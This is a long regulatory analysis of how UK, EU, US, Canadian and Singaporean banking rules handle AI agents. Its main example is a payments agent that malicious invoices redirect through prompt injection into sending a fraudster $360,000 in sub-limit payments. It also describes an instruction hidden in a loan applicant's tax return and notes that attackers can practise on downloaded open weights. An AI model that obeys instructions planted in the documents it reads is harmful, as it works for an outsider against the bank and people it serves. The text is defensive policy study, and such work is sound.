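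DORA requires a bank to consider concentration risk before it signs a contract for a critical or important function. The bank asks whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that supplier for other services. These questions cover only the bank's own dependence, so a bank could have a spare supplier ready and still share its main model with hundreds of other banks. Regulators are better placed to see this sharing, because EU banks must keep a register of their technology contracts, which regulators use to identify critical suppliers. But if the registers record only the vendor, regulators may not see that ten vendors' agents run on the same model.

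The OCC's framework suggests that a bank's internal reports could cover concentrations in its use of AI. A bank that followed the suggestion would learn how many of its own agents run on the same model, but only someone with access to many banks' reports could work out the total across banks.

### When the bank downloads the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. If the hypothetical bank built its agent on such a model and ran it on its own computers, it might have no supplier to question. The developer typically offers the weights without a warranty and may not know that the bank has them.

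Outsourcing rules are hard to apply when a bank only downloads a model from its developer. The US guidance covers any business arrangement, by contract or otherwise, so the bank could treat the developer as a third party, but it would have no service to monitor and no audit rights. DORA defines a technology service as one that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, which a single download doesn't fit easily. UK outsourcing rules cover work that a supplier performs for the bank, and the developer performs none.

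In the US, SR 26-2 doesn't cover this agent either, though the third-party guidance would cover the same agent if the bank had bought it from a vendor. This is odd, because a bank that runs its own model does more of the work and has fewer people to help it.

A bank can solve some problems by running the model itself. Nobody can then change the weights without the bank's knowledge, so test results stay valid as long as the bank leaves the agent's instructions, tools and safeguards alone. Its testers can attack the model as often as they like and examine its inner workings as well as its answers. A bank with skilled engineers could get better evidence than any model maker would have given it.

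Attackers also benefit, because anyone can download the same weights and practise in private, without a supplier that might notice and close the account. The bank has to provide its own version of the safeguards that makers put around their hosted models, which made a large difference in Anthropic's tests. If a researcher finds a new weakness, the bank may hear about it from the news, and then has to find or train a replacement model itself.

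Many banks that use open weights will still have a supplier, such as a cloud host that runs the model or a vendor that built a product on it. The contract covers the host's servers or the vendor's software, and the bank can hold a vendor responsible for how the whole agent behaves. The bank would need to ask which model the product uses, because a vendor that downloaded free weights cannot turn to the model's maker either.

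### The reply that the bank stays responsible

Defenders of the present rules can point out that banks remain responsible despite these gaps. The 2026 proposal keeps the US principle that a bank answers for the work it outsources. DORA makes banks fully responsible for their obligations whatever they outsource, and UK regulators take the same position. The bank is responsible whether the fault lies with the vendor, the maker or the host, even if it can't find the person who wrote the invoice.

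This is a good reply for the payments agent, where the bank loses its own money. The bank chose to let the agent send $10,000 without approval, and it can withdraw that permission at any time without anyone else's consent. It makes sense to hold responsible the party that can most easily limit the damage, whether the model has open weights or is rented.

The rule works less well for finding the weakness. A bank can accept full responsibility for its agent without knowing that outside text can redirect it, and then the rule only determines who pays afterwards. A bank's responsibility also covers only its own losses, so none of the 100 banks in the earlier example would have to protect the other 99.

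The model's maker may bear little of the loss when the model acts on an outsider's instructions. A bank could try to change that by contract, for instance by requiring the maker to cover losses that follow an unannounced change to the model or its safeguards. Customers Bank, where OpenAI's engineers are due to work, may have the leverage to ask for such a term, but a community bank that buys a finished agent from a vendor probably doesn't.

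## Do operational resilience rules cover an agent that keeps running but acts for an attacker?

Operational resilience rules only partly cover such an agent. UK, EU and US rules all treat corrupted data as a kind of incident, even when every system stays up. But a bank usually has to report only serious incidents, and most measures of seriousness are based on how long a service was down or how many customers lost access to it. A redirected agent can steal a lot of money without interrupting any service.

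Suppose the hypothetical bank's payments agent reads a batch of malicious invoices and sends a fraudster 40 payments of $9,000, or $360,000 in total, over two days. Each payment is below the agent's $10,000 limit, there is no outage, and no customer notices anything. The bank discovers the theft on the third morning, when a supplier asks about an unpaid bill. The bank's obligations then depend on whether it is in the UK, the EU or the US.

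### Impact tolerances in the UK

UK banks must list their important business services, meaning those whose disruption could threaten the bank's own soundness or, for larger banks, the country's financial stability. For each service, the bank sets a limit on disruption, called an impact tolerance. The PRA requires banks to state this limit as a length of time and to add other measures where useful. A bank might decide, for example, that customers can go without online payments for at most 24 hours. It then tests whether it could stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios, such as the loss of a data centre. The rules took effect in March 2022, and banks had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances. The rules remain in force, including the duty to keep testing.

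Operational resilience rules probably don't cover the payments agent. An important business service has an identifiable user outside the bank, and the PRA tells banks not to list purely internal services, such as payroll. Paying suppliers is much the same. The rules would cover the agent only if an important service depended on it. For instance, if the agent pays the company that fills the bank's cash machines, the bank might have to include it when mapping what cash withdrawals depend on. Even then, most suppliers wait weeks before stopping work over an unpaid bill, so 40 missed payments would be unlikely to breach a tolerance.

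The rules would clearly cover an agent that carried out customers' payments, and they suit prompt injection better than their wording suggests. According to the PRA, a service that keeps running with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance, and banks should test their recovery plans for failures of integrity as well as availability. Banks should also set tolerances without considering what might cause a disruption or how likely it is, so they can't ignore redirected agents just because no theft through one has been publicly confirmed.

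This kind of failure is harder to measure than an outage. Every impact tolerance must include a length of time, and a bank may also include the volume or value of affected transactions. "No more than 24 hours" is a clear limit for an outage. But if an agent sends one payment in twelve to a thief, the bank has to decide when the service stopped having enough integrity, and it may only be able to do so afterwards. It could add a limit on misdirected payments, such as $100,000, but it would have to come up with that limit itself.

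The tests also won't show whether an invoice can redirect the agent. The PRA wants them to focus on response and recovery, so a test would assume the agent had already been redirected and examine how the bank coped. Such a test is still worth running, because model validation and supplier checks deal mostly with what happens before a theft.

### Telling UK regulators

UK banks report incidents under separate rules, which will change on 18 March 2027. Until then, a bank must tell its regulators about anything they would reasonably expect to be told. *Reporting operational incidents* is from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. The indicators it lists include material disruption, harm to many customers, unauthorised access to information systems, and the "unavailability or control" of IT systems. "Control" here presumably means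 that somebody else has taken control. That fits the redirected agent reasonably well, since for two days a fraudster decided where some of the bank's money went.

The FCA's rulebook also requires a firm to immediately report any significant fraud against it. To judge significance, a bank must consider both how much it lost and whether the fraud reflects weak internal controls. This fraud rule is separate from the resilience rules and is probably the strongest reason to report the $360,000 theft.

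From March 2027, the bank will first have to decide whether it has had an "operational incident". PRA's *SS1/26* (2026) defines this as an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts the bank's operations and either disrupts a service to an outside user or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that user's data. The 40 payments would count as linked events if they had the same cause. The bank must report the incident if it could threaten the bank's soundness or, for systemically important banks, UK financial stability. FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) adds intolerable harm to consumers and risks to the market as grounds for reporting. The first report is due within 24 hours of the bank deciding that an incident meets a threshold, and the final one normally within 30 working days of resolving the incident.

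The theft probably fails both tests. The bank has lost its own money, and its suppliers are not obviously users of its services, although the PRA includes "other legal entities" among possible users. A loss of $360,000 is also very unlikely to threaten a bank's soundness. The general duty to inform regulators will remain, so the bank might still have to tell them, but not on the new form or within 24 hours.

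A bank whose agent pays customers' bills could have much less time to report an incident. The FCA's *Incident reporting* (2026) confirms that the new rules still require firms that provide payment services to report a major incident within four hours of detecting it. One of the FCA's examples is a cyber incident that locks users out for more than two hours and affects over 5,000 users and over 10% of transactions, worth more than £100,000. Forty payments to a fraudster would match that example in value but probably in no other way. The examples are not fixed thresholds, but all of them involve people who can't reach their accounts, make payments or receive money.

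### DORA's test for a major incident

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which is in force, sets numerical thresholds for classifying incidents at EU banks as major. An incident that affects critical services is major if it meets at least two of the six thresholds below, or if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the bank's systems that may lead to data losses.

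| Threshold | When an incident meets it | The $360,000 theft |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Main tests: over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, or over 10% of average daily transactions by number or value | Possibly |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a material loss of clients, or failure to meet regulatory requirements | Not unless the news gets out |
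| Duration | Over 24 hours in total, or over two hours' downtime for a critical or important function | Yes, at two days |
| Geography | An impact in two or more EU countries | Probably not |
| Data losses | Damage to data that harms the bank's business objectives or its compliance | Arguable |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses over €100,000 | Yes |

The theft clearly meets two thresholds without any outage. Stolen funds count as losses, and the bank must count the full amount without subtracting anything it recovers. Duration runs from the start of the incident until the bank resolves it, so an attack that goes unnoticed for three weeks has a duration of at least three weeks, even if the agent never stops working.

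The incident may meet a third threshold, which is 10% of the average number of daily payments. If the agent handles 5,000 invoices a month, it pays about 240 each working day, so the threshold is 24. The 40 redirected payments exceed this if the bank compares the incident's total with one day's average, as the wording suggests. But they would be a tiny share if the bank treated all its payments, including its customers', as one service.

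The harder condition to meet is that the incident must affect critical services. It can do so in three ways. It can affect systems that support a critical or important function, but paying suppliers probably isn't one. It can affect a financial service that requires authorisation, but a bank needs no authorisation to pay its own bills. Or it can be a successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the bank's systems.

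Whether the fraudster gained "access" is debatable. The fraudster never logged in, and the agent used only permissions that the bank had given it, so on a narrow reading nothing accessed the payment system without authority. On a broader reading, anyone who can make the system send money, even indirectly, has access to it, and the bank never authorised the fraudster. The broader reading fits the regulation's purpose better, since the European Commission wanted to catch malicious intrusions even when their effects aren't yet known. But the Commission's examples of such effects are data breaches and leaks, so a bank's lawyers could fairly argue for the narrow reading.

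If the incident is major, the bank must send its national regulator a first notification within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. National regulators pass reports from the largest euro-area banks to the European Central Bank. If the incident isn't major, DORA doesn't require the bank to report it, even though the theft was more than twice the economic threshold.

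The answer would be clearer for an agent that pays customers' bills. Payment services require regulatory authorisation, so the same 40 payments would affect a critical service, and the loss and duration would make the incident major. The bank would also have to tell the affected customers without undue delay.

DORA deals well with an attacker who keeps each theft small. Every month, a bank has to check for incidents that recur within six months and share an apparent root cause. If together they meet the test for a major incident, the bank must treat them as a single major incident. Ten thefts of €15,000 would together pass the economic threshold. But the rule depends on the bank recognising that the thefts share a cause, which it won't do if staff record each one as an ordinary fake invoice.

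### Threat-led testing under DORA

DORA also requires threat-led penetration testing, the resilience test most likely to reveal that an agent can be redirected. Regulators select larger and riskier banks, which must undergo the test at least every three years. Testers study how real criminals operate, then imitate them against the live systems behind critical or important functions. Few of the bank's staff know about the test while it is happening. A team trying to make the bank send money to the wrong account might naturally email an invoice to its payments agent.

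But the team might not try, because it bases its scenarios on intelligence about actual attackers. No theft through a bank's own agent has been confirmed, so stolen passwords and phishing may look more realistic. The test would also leave out an agent that supports no critical or important function, and the supplier payments agent may be one. And three years is a long time between tests when the weakness changes with each new model. DORA's wider testing programme requires banks to test systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year, and those tests would be a better occasion to repeat an attack on an agent.

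### The US sound practices and the 36-hour rule

The US has no binding equivalent of an impact tolerance. The closest thing is *Sound Practices to Strengthen Operational Resilience*, which the three banking agencies issued in 2020 for the largest banks, mainly those with at least $250 billion in assets. The paper brings together existing rules and guidance without adding requirements. It suggests that a bank set a "tolerance for disruption" for its critical operations and core business lines, and test whether it could stay within that tolerance. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025) still listed the paper among the agency's guidance. Even at a very large bank, paying suppliers would rarely count as a critical operation or a core business line.

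The US rule on notifying regulators is binding, and the version for OCC-supervised banks was still in the federal code on 4 June 2026, as eCFR's *§ 53.1 Authority, purpose, and scope* shows. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) sets out two steps. A "computer-security incident" is an event that causes "actual harm" to a computer system or its data, by compromising their confidentiality, integrity or availability. It becomes a "notification incident" if it has materially disrupted or degraded one of the following, or is reasonably likely to:

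- the bank's ability to carry out its operations or to serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cost the bank material revenue, profit or value
- operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability

The bank must then tell its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that a notification incident has occurred.

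The theft arguably passes the first step. If the bank's records list payments to suppliers that actually went to a thief, the attack has harmed the integrity of its information. The bank could reply that its payment log correctly shows which accounts received the money. The agencies didn't settle what counts as "actual harm", which the law firm Cooley considers a high standard. They first proposed a broader definition but narrowed it after most commenters called it too broad.

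The case fails at the second step. The agent paid most of the bank's suppliers on time, no customer lost access to anything, and $360,000 is not a material sum for most banks. The bank therefore doesn't have to give notice within 36 hours. The agent's vendor doesn't have to notify the bank either, because that duty applies to incidents that materially disrupt or degrade a service for at least four hours, and the vendor's service ran normally.

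Even in a more serious case, a bank could have more than 36 hours from the start of the incident to report it. Cooley argues that the limit often excludes time spent investigating, because the 36 hours begin only when the bank determines that the incident meets both definitions. Investigating a redirected agent could take much longer than noticing an outage.

The bank must still file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. This duty covers suspected crimes of $25,000 or more even if the bank has no suspect. The report is due within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 if there is no suspect. If the theft is still going on, the bank must also phone law enforcement and its regulator immediately. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC adopted the 36-hour rule partly because these reports don't always reach them in time. The bank might also report the theft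 as invoice fraud without mentioning the agent.

| Rule | Does the $360,000 theft qualify? | Who must hear about it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| UK, until March 2027 | Probably, as a significant fraud | The FCA, immediately, and the PRA if it would reasonably expect notice |
| UK incident rules from March 2027 | Probably not | Nobody under these rules, but the general duties remain |
| DORA | Only if the fraudster gained "access" or the agent supports a critical service | The national regulator, within four hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness |
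| US 36-hour rule | No | Nobody |
| US suspicious activity rule | Yes | FinCEN, within 30 days, or 60 without a suspect |

### Interruption and wrong action

The table and much of the agencies' own language support the common complaint that resilience rules are mainly about outages. In the US, the main examples of notification incidents are an attack that floods a bank's systems with traffic and a hack that disables its operations. In the UK, a tolerance must include a length of time. Neither regime includes a measure of how many wrong actions a working system may take.

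These rules' definitions cover wrong action quite well, so the complaint goes too far if it means that the rules ignore it. The US rule protects the integrity of information, and DORA covers a loss of trust in the source of data, which is close to what happens when an agent treats a stranger's instructions as the bank's. The FCA lists "manipulation" among the kinds of disruption a bank will be able to select on the new UK form. In an example from the PRA, an analyst uploads the wrong payment file, a later check misses it, and the bank sends money to the wrong people, which counts as an incident even if no system stops.

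So most of the gap is in the thresholds. Only DORA sets a fixed sum of money that a theft alone can exceed, and it also requires an effect on critical services. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) records that seven respondents wanted to limit reporting to important business services, which would have excluded most internal agents. The PRA refused because an incident outside those services could still threaten a bank. Several other respondents wanted fixed thresholds like DORA's, but the PRA continued to rely on judgement because the same incident can affect two banks very differently.

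That is a fair reason for ordinary outages. For redirected agents, though, a fixed sum has an advantage, because a bank can easily dismiss a small theft as unimportant without asking whether the same method could work again. A loss of $360,000 may be trivial to a large bank, but it shows that an outsider could control the agent for two days.

The rules also have a gap for near misses. Under the new UK rules, a bank doesn't have to report an attack it stopped in time, although the FCA says the bank should consider whether its general duties still apply. This is sensible for failed attempts to swamp a website, which regulators hear about constantly. A report of an injection that got past the model and was stopped only by a payment limit would be more useful, because the same wording might succeed at a bank with a higher limit. DORA lets banks voluntarily report significant cyber threats, but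 only those that are highly probable and potentially serious.

### Recovering from 40 bad payments

A bank can often end an outage by restarting a system or switching to a backup. Restarting the payments agent wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse, because the model isn't broken and the malicious invoices are still in the mailbox, where the agent may read them again. A backup agent that runs on the same model could also follow the invoices' instructions.

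The bank first has to stop the agent, which interrupts a service that the attack left running. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, particularly if a bank can't be sure of the integrity of its data. It also says that an impact tolerance shouldn't force a bank into inappropriate action. Under DORA, switching off an agent for more than two hours would count as downtime if the agent supports a critical function. A bank may therefore have more to report if it responds properly, and its staff should know in advance that this is acceptable.

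The bank must then find the bad payments. Over two days, the agent would have made about 480 payments, of which 40 were wrong. If the bank has a reliable list of its suppliers' accounts, a simple program could find those 40 in minutes. The work is harder if the agent can also edit the list, because a changed account number makes a bad payment look correct. The bank would then need an older copy of the list or have to telephone its suppliers. It also can't assume that the attack began with the first complaint. Checking back a month means checking 5,000 payments, and the bank needs logs that link each payment to the text the agent had read. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, an injected instruction could survive in them.

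Getting the money back depends on acting quickly and on other banks' cooperation. The bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze or return the payments, but instant payments are generally final, and a thief will usually move the money quickly. Recovery is a little easier if all 40 payments went to one account, since only one receiving bank has to act. If the money went to several customers by mistake, reversing the payments can cause new problems. In the PRA's example of the wrong payment file, the bank reverses the transactions by hand, and users wait even longer for access to their funds.

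Meanwhile, staff still have to pay the real suppliers. At ten minutes each, 240 invoices a day would take 40 hours, a full day's work for five people. A bank that moved those people to other jobs when it introduced the agent may no longer have five people who know how to do the work. Paying invoices without the agent is a good subject for a resilience test because the bank can practise it without knowing how an attacker would get in. The OCC's framework for examiners also suggests this kind of preparation, since Morrison Foerster reports that it covers suspending an agent and falling back on other processes.

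Deciding when to turn the agent back on may be the hardest part of recovery. After an ordinary software attack, engineers repair the flaw and test the repair. Prompt injection has no such repair, and an attacker can reword an invoice that the bank has learned to block. It would be safer for the bank to restart the agent only after limiting what it can do, such as by allowing it to pay only accounts already on file.

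### What supervisors said about recovery in 2026

Supervisors became more worried about recovery during 2026, though most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Anand and colleagues reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Three people familiar with the supervisors' thinking said they feared that rapid advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than expected. An executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage within six months. Some sources mentioned both cyberattacks and "rogue agents" as possible threats to global financial stability.

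These accounts are not published policy, and they don't show that either institution is considering prompt injection. Most of the incidents in the report are of another kind. CrowdStrike, a security company, said that a person in China had probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks. A bank preparing for that would invest in clean backups and ways to rebuild its network. These measures are worthwhile, but they would not help the bank find 40 bad payments among 480 good ones.

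According to Anand and colleagues, US regulators asked banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Those questions were closer to the problem. To answer honestly, the hypothetical bank would have to say how quickly it could stop its payments agent and who would pay the suppliers afterwards.

The OCC has meanwhile rescinded its recovery planning guidelines for large banks because it no longer considered them necessary (Gibson Dunn, *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report*, 2026). The contrast with Europe is smaller than it looks, because those guidelines mainly covered how a bank would restore its financial strength after severe stress, whereas the European supervisors seem to be concerned with recovering from technological damage.

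Supervisors also want to use incident reports to spot when many banks could fail together. The PRA plans to use the reports to find weaknesses across the industry and to share anonymised trends. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC hoped that early notice would let them react before a threat became systemic. Reporting works for a cloud outage, which is large enough at each bank for all of them to report it. It works less well when one malicious invoice succeeds at many banks that share a model, because each may lose too little to report. A supervisor could then learn of the attack only after someone had used it for something much bigger.

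## How do model risk and AI rules outside the United States treat agents?

The rules Canada and Singapore have written are broad enough to cover the hypothetical bank's payments agent. The UK's model risk principles probably cover it too, but only at banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The EU's AI Act contains the most specific duty to protect AI systems from manipulation, but that duty doesn't cover an agent that pays suppliers.

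The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published *Model risk management principles for banks*, usually called SS1/23, in 2023. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, issued *Guideline E-23*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its AI guidelines on 7 October 2026, as Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The EU's AI Act is a 2024 law that applies to AI in every industry, including banking.

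| Rules | Do they cover language model agents? | Do they name manipulation or require tests for it? | Do they bind banks? | When do they apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS1/23 (UK) | Probably, at UK-incorporated banks with approval to use internal models for capital | No | As supervisory expectations | Since 17 May 2024 |
| E-23 (Canada) | Yes, through a broad definition of a model | No, but they call for a cybersecurity risk assessment before deployment | As supervisory expectations | From 1 May 2027 |
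| AI guidelines (Singapore) | Yes, explicitly | MAS named prompt injection when it consulted on the draft | As supervisory expectations | In two stages, October 2027 and October 2028 |
| AI Act (EU) | Yes, but most duties apply only to high-risk uses | Yes, for high-risk uses | Yes, with fines | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 under a postponement, originally 2 August 2026 |

As of December 2026, only the UK principles have taken effect in a form that could cover the payments agent. Coverage also depends on where the bank runs the agent. Suppose the hypothetical bank is American and runs the same agent from branches in London, Toronto, Singapore and Frankfurt. SS1/23 excludes foreign banks' UK branches, while E-23 includes foreign banks' Canadian ones. The Singapore guidelines apply to all financial institutions. In Frankfurt, the agent is an AI system under the AI Act, but the Act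 imposes almost no duties on the bank for it.

### Canada: the agent is covered, the attack isn't named

OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI methods, that processes input data to generate results. The results don't have to be numerical, so a Canadian bank doesn't need to debate whether a payment is a "quantitative estimate". A model's output is still supposed to reach business lines and control functions in a useful format, which suggests the older idea that somebody reads it before anything happens. A bank would be unwise to exclude its agent on the basis of that phrase. When commenters complained that the definition was too broad, Munipalle, in *Guideline E-23*, replied for the regulator that it had left the definition "intentionally broad".

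The definition of model risk is also broad. It covers harm from a model's design, development, deployment or use, so a bank doesn't have to decide whether a redirected payment was an error or a misuse.

The bank next has to give the agent a risk rating. OSFI's suggested factors include the model's autonomy, the reliability of its data inputs and its potential security impact. The payments agent would rate as high risk on all three, because it acts without approval on text that strangers write. The OCC's framework has no factor that covers the trustworthiness of an agent's inputs as directly.

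OSFI also wants the rating to reflect inherent risk, the risk before any controls. A Canadian bank therefore can't use a prompt injection filter to move its agent into a lower tier and review it less often. This rule is sensible because defences against prompt injection tend to fail once attackers adapt to them. The $10,000 payment limit is harder to classify. It could be a control, which wouldn't lower the rating, or part of the agent's design, which might.

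A reviewer independent of the developers then checks that the agent works as intended and is fit for its purpose. OSFI leaves the choice of tests to the bank, and its examples wouldn't lead a reviewer to test the agent with a malicious invoice. The data checks it recommends look for outliers, missing values and inconsistencies, mainly in the data used to build a model, and a well-written malicious invoice could pass all of them.

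The cybersecurity risk assessment is more promising. OSFI expects the bank to assess cybersecurity risk before it puts a model into service, and expects developers, reviewers and technology staff to work together at that stage. Somebody therefore has to consider how an attacker could exploit this particular agent, which SR 11-7 did not ensure. The assessment could still miss the risk of outside text redirecting the agent if it covered only servers, passwords and access rights.

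E-23 also deals fairly well with suppliers that change their models. Banks should monitor external dependencies, such as version updates, and review a model again when its algorithms or supporting components change, though they still have to find out about the change.

Approval may be the weakest point. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since no bank can buy a language model immune to prompt injection. But the second option would let the hypothetical bank record that outside text can redirect its agent, explain that the savings are worth the risk, and add no controls.

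### The EU: the attack is named, the agent isn't covered

The AI Act has nearly the opposite gap. Its definition of an AI system includes machines that work with some autonomy and produce decisions affecting "physical or virtual environments", which covers an agent that sends money. But the Act's main duties apply to systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk.

For banks, the most important use on the list is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them credit scores. The list also includes pricing life and health insurance, and choosing or managing staff. It specifically excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

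The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and in particular to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". That describes prompt injection well, because the author of a malicious document is an unauthorised third party trying to change what the system does. The Act also lists specific attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake". A lawyer could argue that an agent that follows a planted instruction has made no mistake, but the general duty covers the attack either way.

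The Act also requires companies to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, before the systems go into service. It doesn't prescribe a prompt injection test, but a company would struggle to show that its system resists manipulation without testing it against such attacks.

A bank might use an agent to assess personal loan applications by reading applicants' tax returns, and an applicant might hide an instruction in a return to treat the income as verified. The EU AI Act's duties apply because the agent assesses individuals' creditworthiness. If the bank built the agent, it is the "provider" and must make the agent resistant to such attacks. If it bought the agent, most of that work falls on the vendor, but the bank must follow the vendor's instructions, assign people to oversee the agent and monitor its performance. The Act allows an exemption for systems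 that only do preparatory work for another system, but a bank cannot use it for an agent that profiles people.

The payments agent would almost certainly fall outside the list, because it pays bills and doesn't judge anyone's credit. Even an agent that decided which suppliers to pay in advance would usually be assessing companies, and the credit category covers only natural persons. Such an agent might be covered if it judged whether a self-employed cleaner was creditworthy enough for an advance.

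So the Act would cover an attack that gets one consumer an undeserved €5,000 loan, but not an attack that makes the payments agent send €1 million of the bank's money to a thief. This fits the Act's main purpose, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The bank's own losses fall under financial regulation, including DORA.

One part of the Act could indirectly help the hypothetical bank's payments agent, which may run on one of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to carry out adversarial testing and protect their models' security. But this testing concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public, so a developer could do it thoroughly without testing an agent that reads invoices.

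The Act has stronger enforcement than the other three texts. A company that breaches the Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the necessary technical standards weren't ready. EU lawmakers then backed a start date of December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and even the lending agent doesn't have to meet the duties until they begin.

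### The UK: two years of broad principles

The UK offers the only practical experience of applying broad model rules to language models, because SS1/23 has been in effect since May 2024. Its scope is a poor fit for agents because it applies to banks with permission to use internal models for regulatory capital, which is unrelated to whether a bank uses agents. A digital bank without that permission could automate all its payments and remain outside the principles, although the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) says such banks are welcome to consider them.

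For banks within scope, the PRA's definition of a model is wider than SR 11-7's because it allows qualitative outputs. The PRA narrows it somewhat by describing models' outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, none of which describes a payment well. In practice, banks still seem to treat generative AI systems as models. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record members saying that these systems often rank as high risk under frameworks such as SS1/23, and a bank would have no reason to rank them if it didn't regard them as models.

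SS1/23 would call for the bank to list the payments agent in its inventory, arrange an independent review of it and name a senior manager to answer for the bank's model risk framework. These are advantages over the US position. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes SS1/23 as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite", though it sets expectations rather than rules.

The tests the PRA describes are much less suited to the agent. It expects developers to check a model against past observations and plausible changes in the economy, the market and the customer base. A validator who followed this literally might test how the payments agent performs in a recession. Sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see how the output changes, could include hostile text, but the PRA doesn't mention such text.

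UK banks have found the principles hard to apply to AI. In October 2025, almost 17 months after SS1/23 took effect, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) held a roundtable with heads of model risk and other participants from ten banks and building societies. They reported structural gaps in how banks classify, list, monitor and validate AI models. Oliver Wyman sells advice on such problems, but the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) also records several participants raising problems with using traditional validation for AI.

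### Singapore: explicit coverage, in stages

The Singapore guidelines are the clearest about scope. They apply to all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* by Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. Financial institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). So the hypothetical bank couldn't exclude its agent from the guidelines on the grounds that the model belongs to a supplier.

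Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* lists prompt injection, hallucinations and data leakage among the new dangers that MAS associated with generative AI and agents in its November 2025 consultation. That makes the draft a better start than rules written with only numerical models in mind, but a bank must still decide how many attacks to try, who should design them and what success rate is too high.

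Under the MAS timetable, institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027. The most relevant part, the controls that apply over an AI system's life, follows by 7 October 2028, along with expectations about staff and other capabilities. A bank could therefore have a board policy on AI a year before MAS expects it to have the controls that would govern the payments agent day to day. By October 2028, any agent a bank tests today will probably run on a very different model.

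MAS has published more practical material in the meantime. In March 2026 it released a handbook with case studies, developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. In July it published an industry white paper on safeguards for agents as they carry out financial tasks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The white paper proposes a framework and doesn't add to what MAS expects of banks.

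### Is broad coverage enough?

Under broad rules, banks and examiners don't have to argue over whether an agent is a model, and regulators don't have to rewrite the rules each time the technology changes. The Bank of England defends SS1/23 on roughly these grounds. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, the Bank says the principles are technology-agnostic but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The blog also reported that the Bank planned to build on them during 2026. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, made a similar case for principles that institutions can apply proportionately as AI evolves.

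Much of the industry agrees. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, and Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, told the UK finance minister in *Letter from Sarah Breeden, Sam Woods to Chancellor* that most participants in the Bank's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and that the industry supported the existing framework. In Singapore, the industry group ASIFMA (2026) strongly supported the aims of the draft guidelines. These views should be discounted somewhat, because firms usually prefer general principles to detailed requirements. The roundtable participants were also asked about AI as a whole, and might have answered differently if asked how to test an agent that reads strangers' emails.

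The argument against broad principles is that a bank can comply with one and still not know what to test. Vague expectations may not make deployment easier either. The Bank of England found that banks' risk teams were cautious about AI in ways that could delay its use. Possible reasons included a shortage of expertise and the wish to show comprehensively that the bank had met supervisors' expectations, which is hard to do when nobody has said what would be sufficient.

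Ratings may also become less useful if a bank ranks every generative AI system as high risk. The payments agent would get the same rating as an assistant that drafts memos, and validators may spend as long on the assistant as on the agent. Members of the Bank of England's consortium suggested letting mitigating factors lower some ratings. That would help if the factor were a person who approves each payment, but it would be riskier if the factor were a filter that had performed well on a public benchmark. The suggestion would also conflict with OSFI's view that controls shouldn't drive the rating.

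In its June minutes, the consortium emphasised testing both the whole AI system and its individual parts, because a supplier can update one model independently of the rest. This was a suggestion from members, not a supervisory expectation. For the payments agent, it would mean testing the language model together with the mailbox and the payment tool, and repeating the test after any of them is updated.

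Some authorities have started to doubt that general principles will be enough for agents. In a speech that covered agents in payments and trading, Breeden said that the biggest issues were likely to be for regulation and industry standards. GRIP's *Bank of England calls for agentic AI regulation* interpreted the speech as questioning whether the current framework is adequate. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but can't bind banks itself, called for tighter controls on agents, warning of risks that can "materialise at great speed" (The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026)). MAS's guidelines already cover agents explicitly, but Tan reports that it plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

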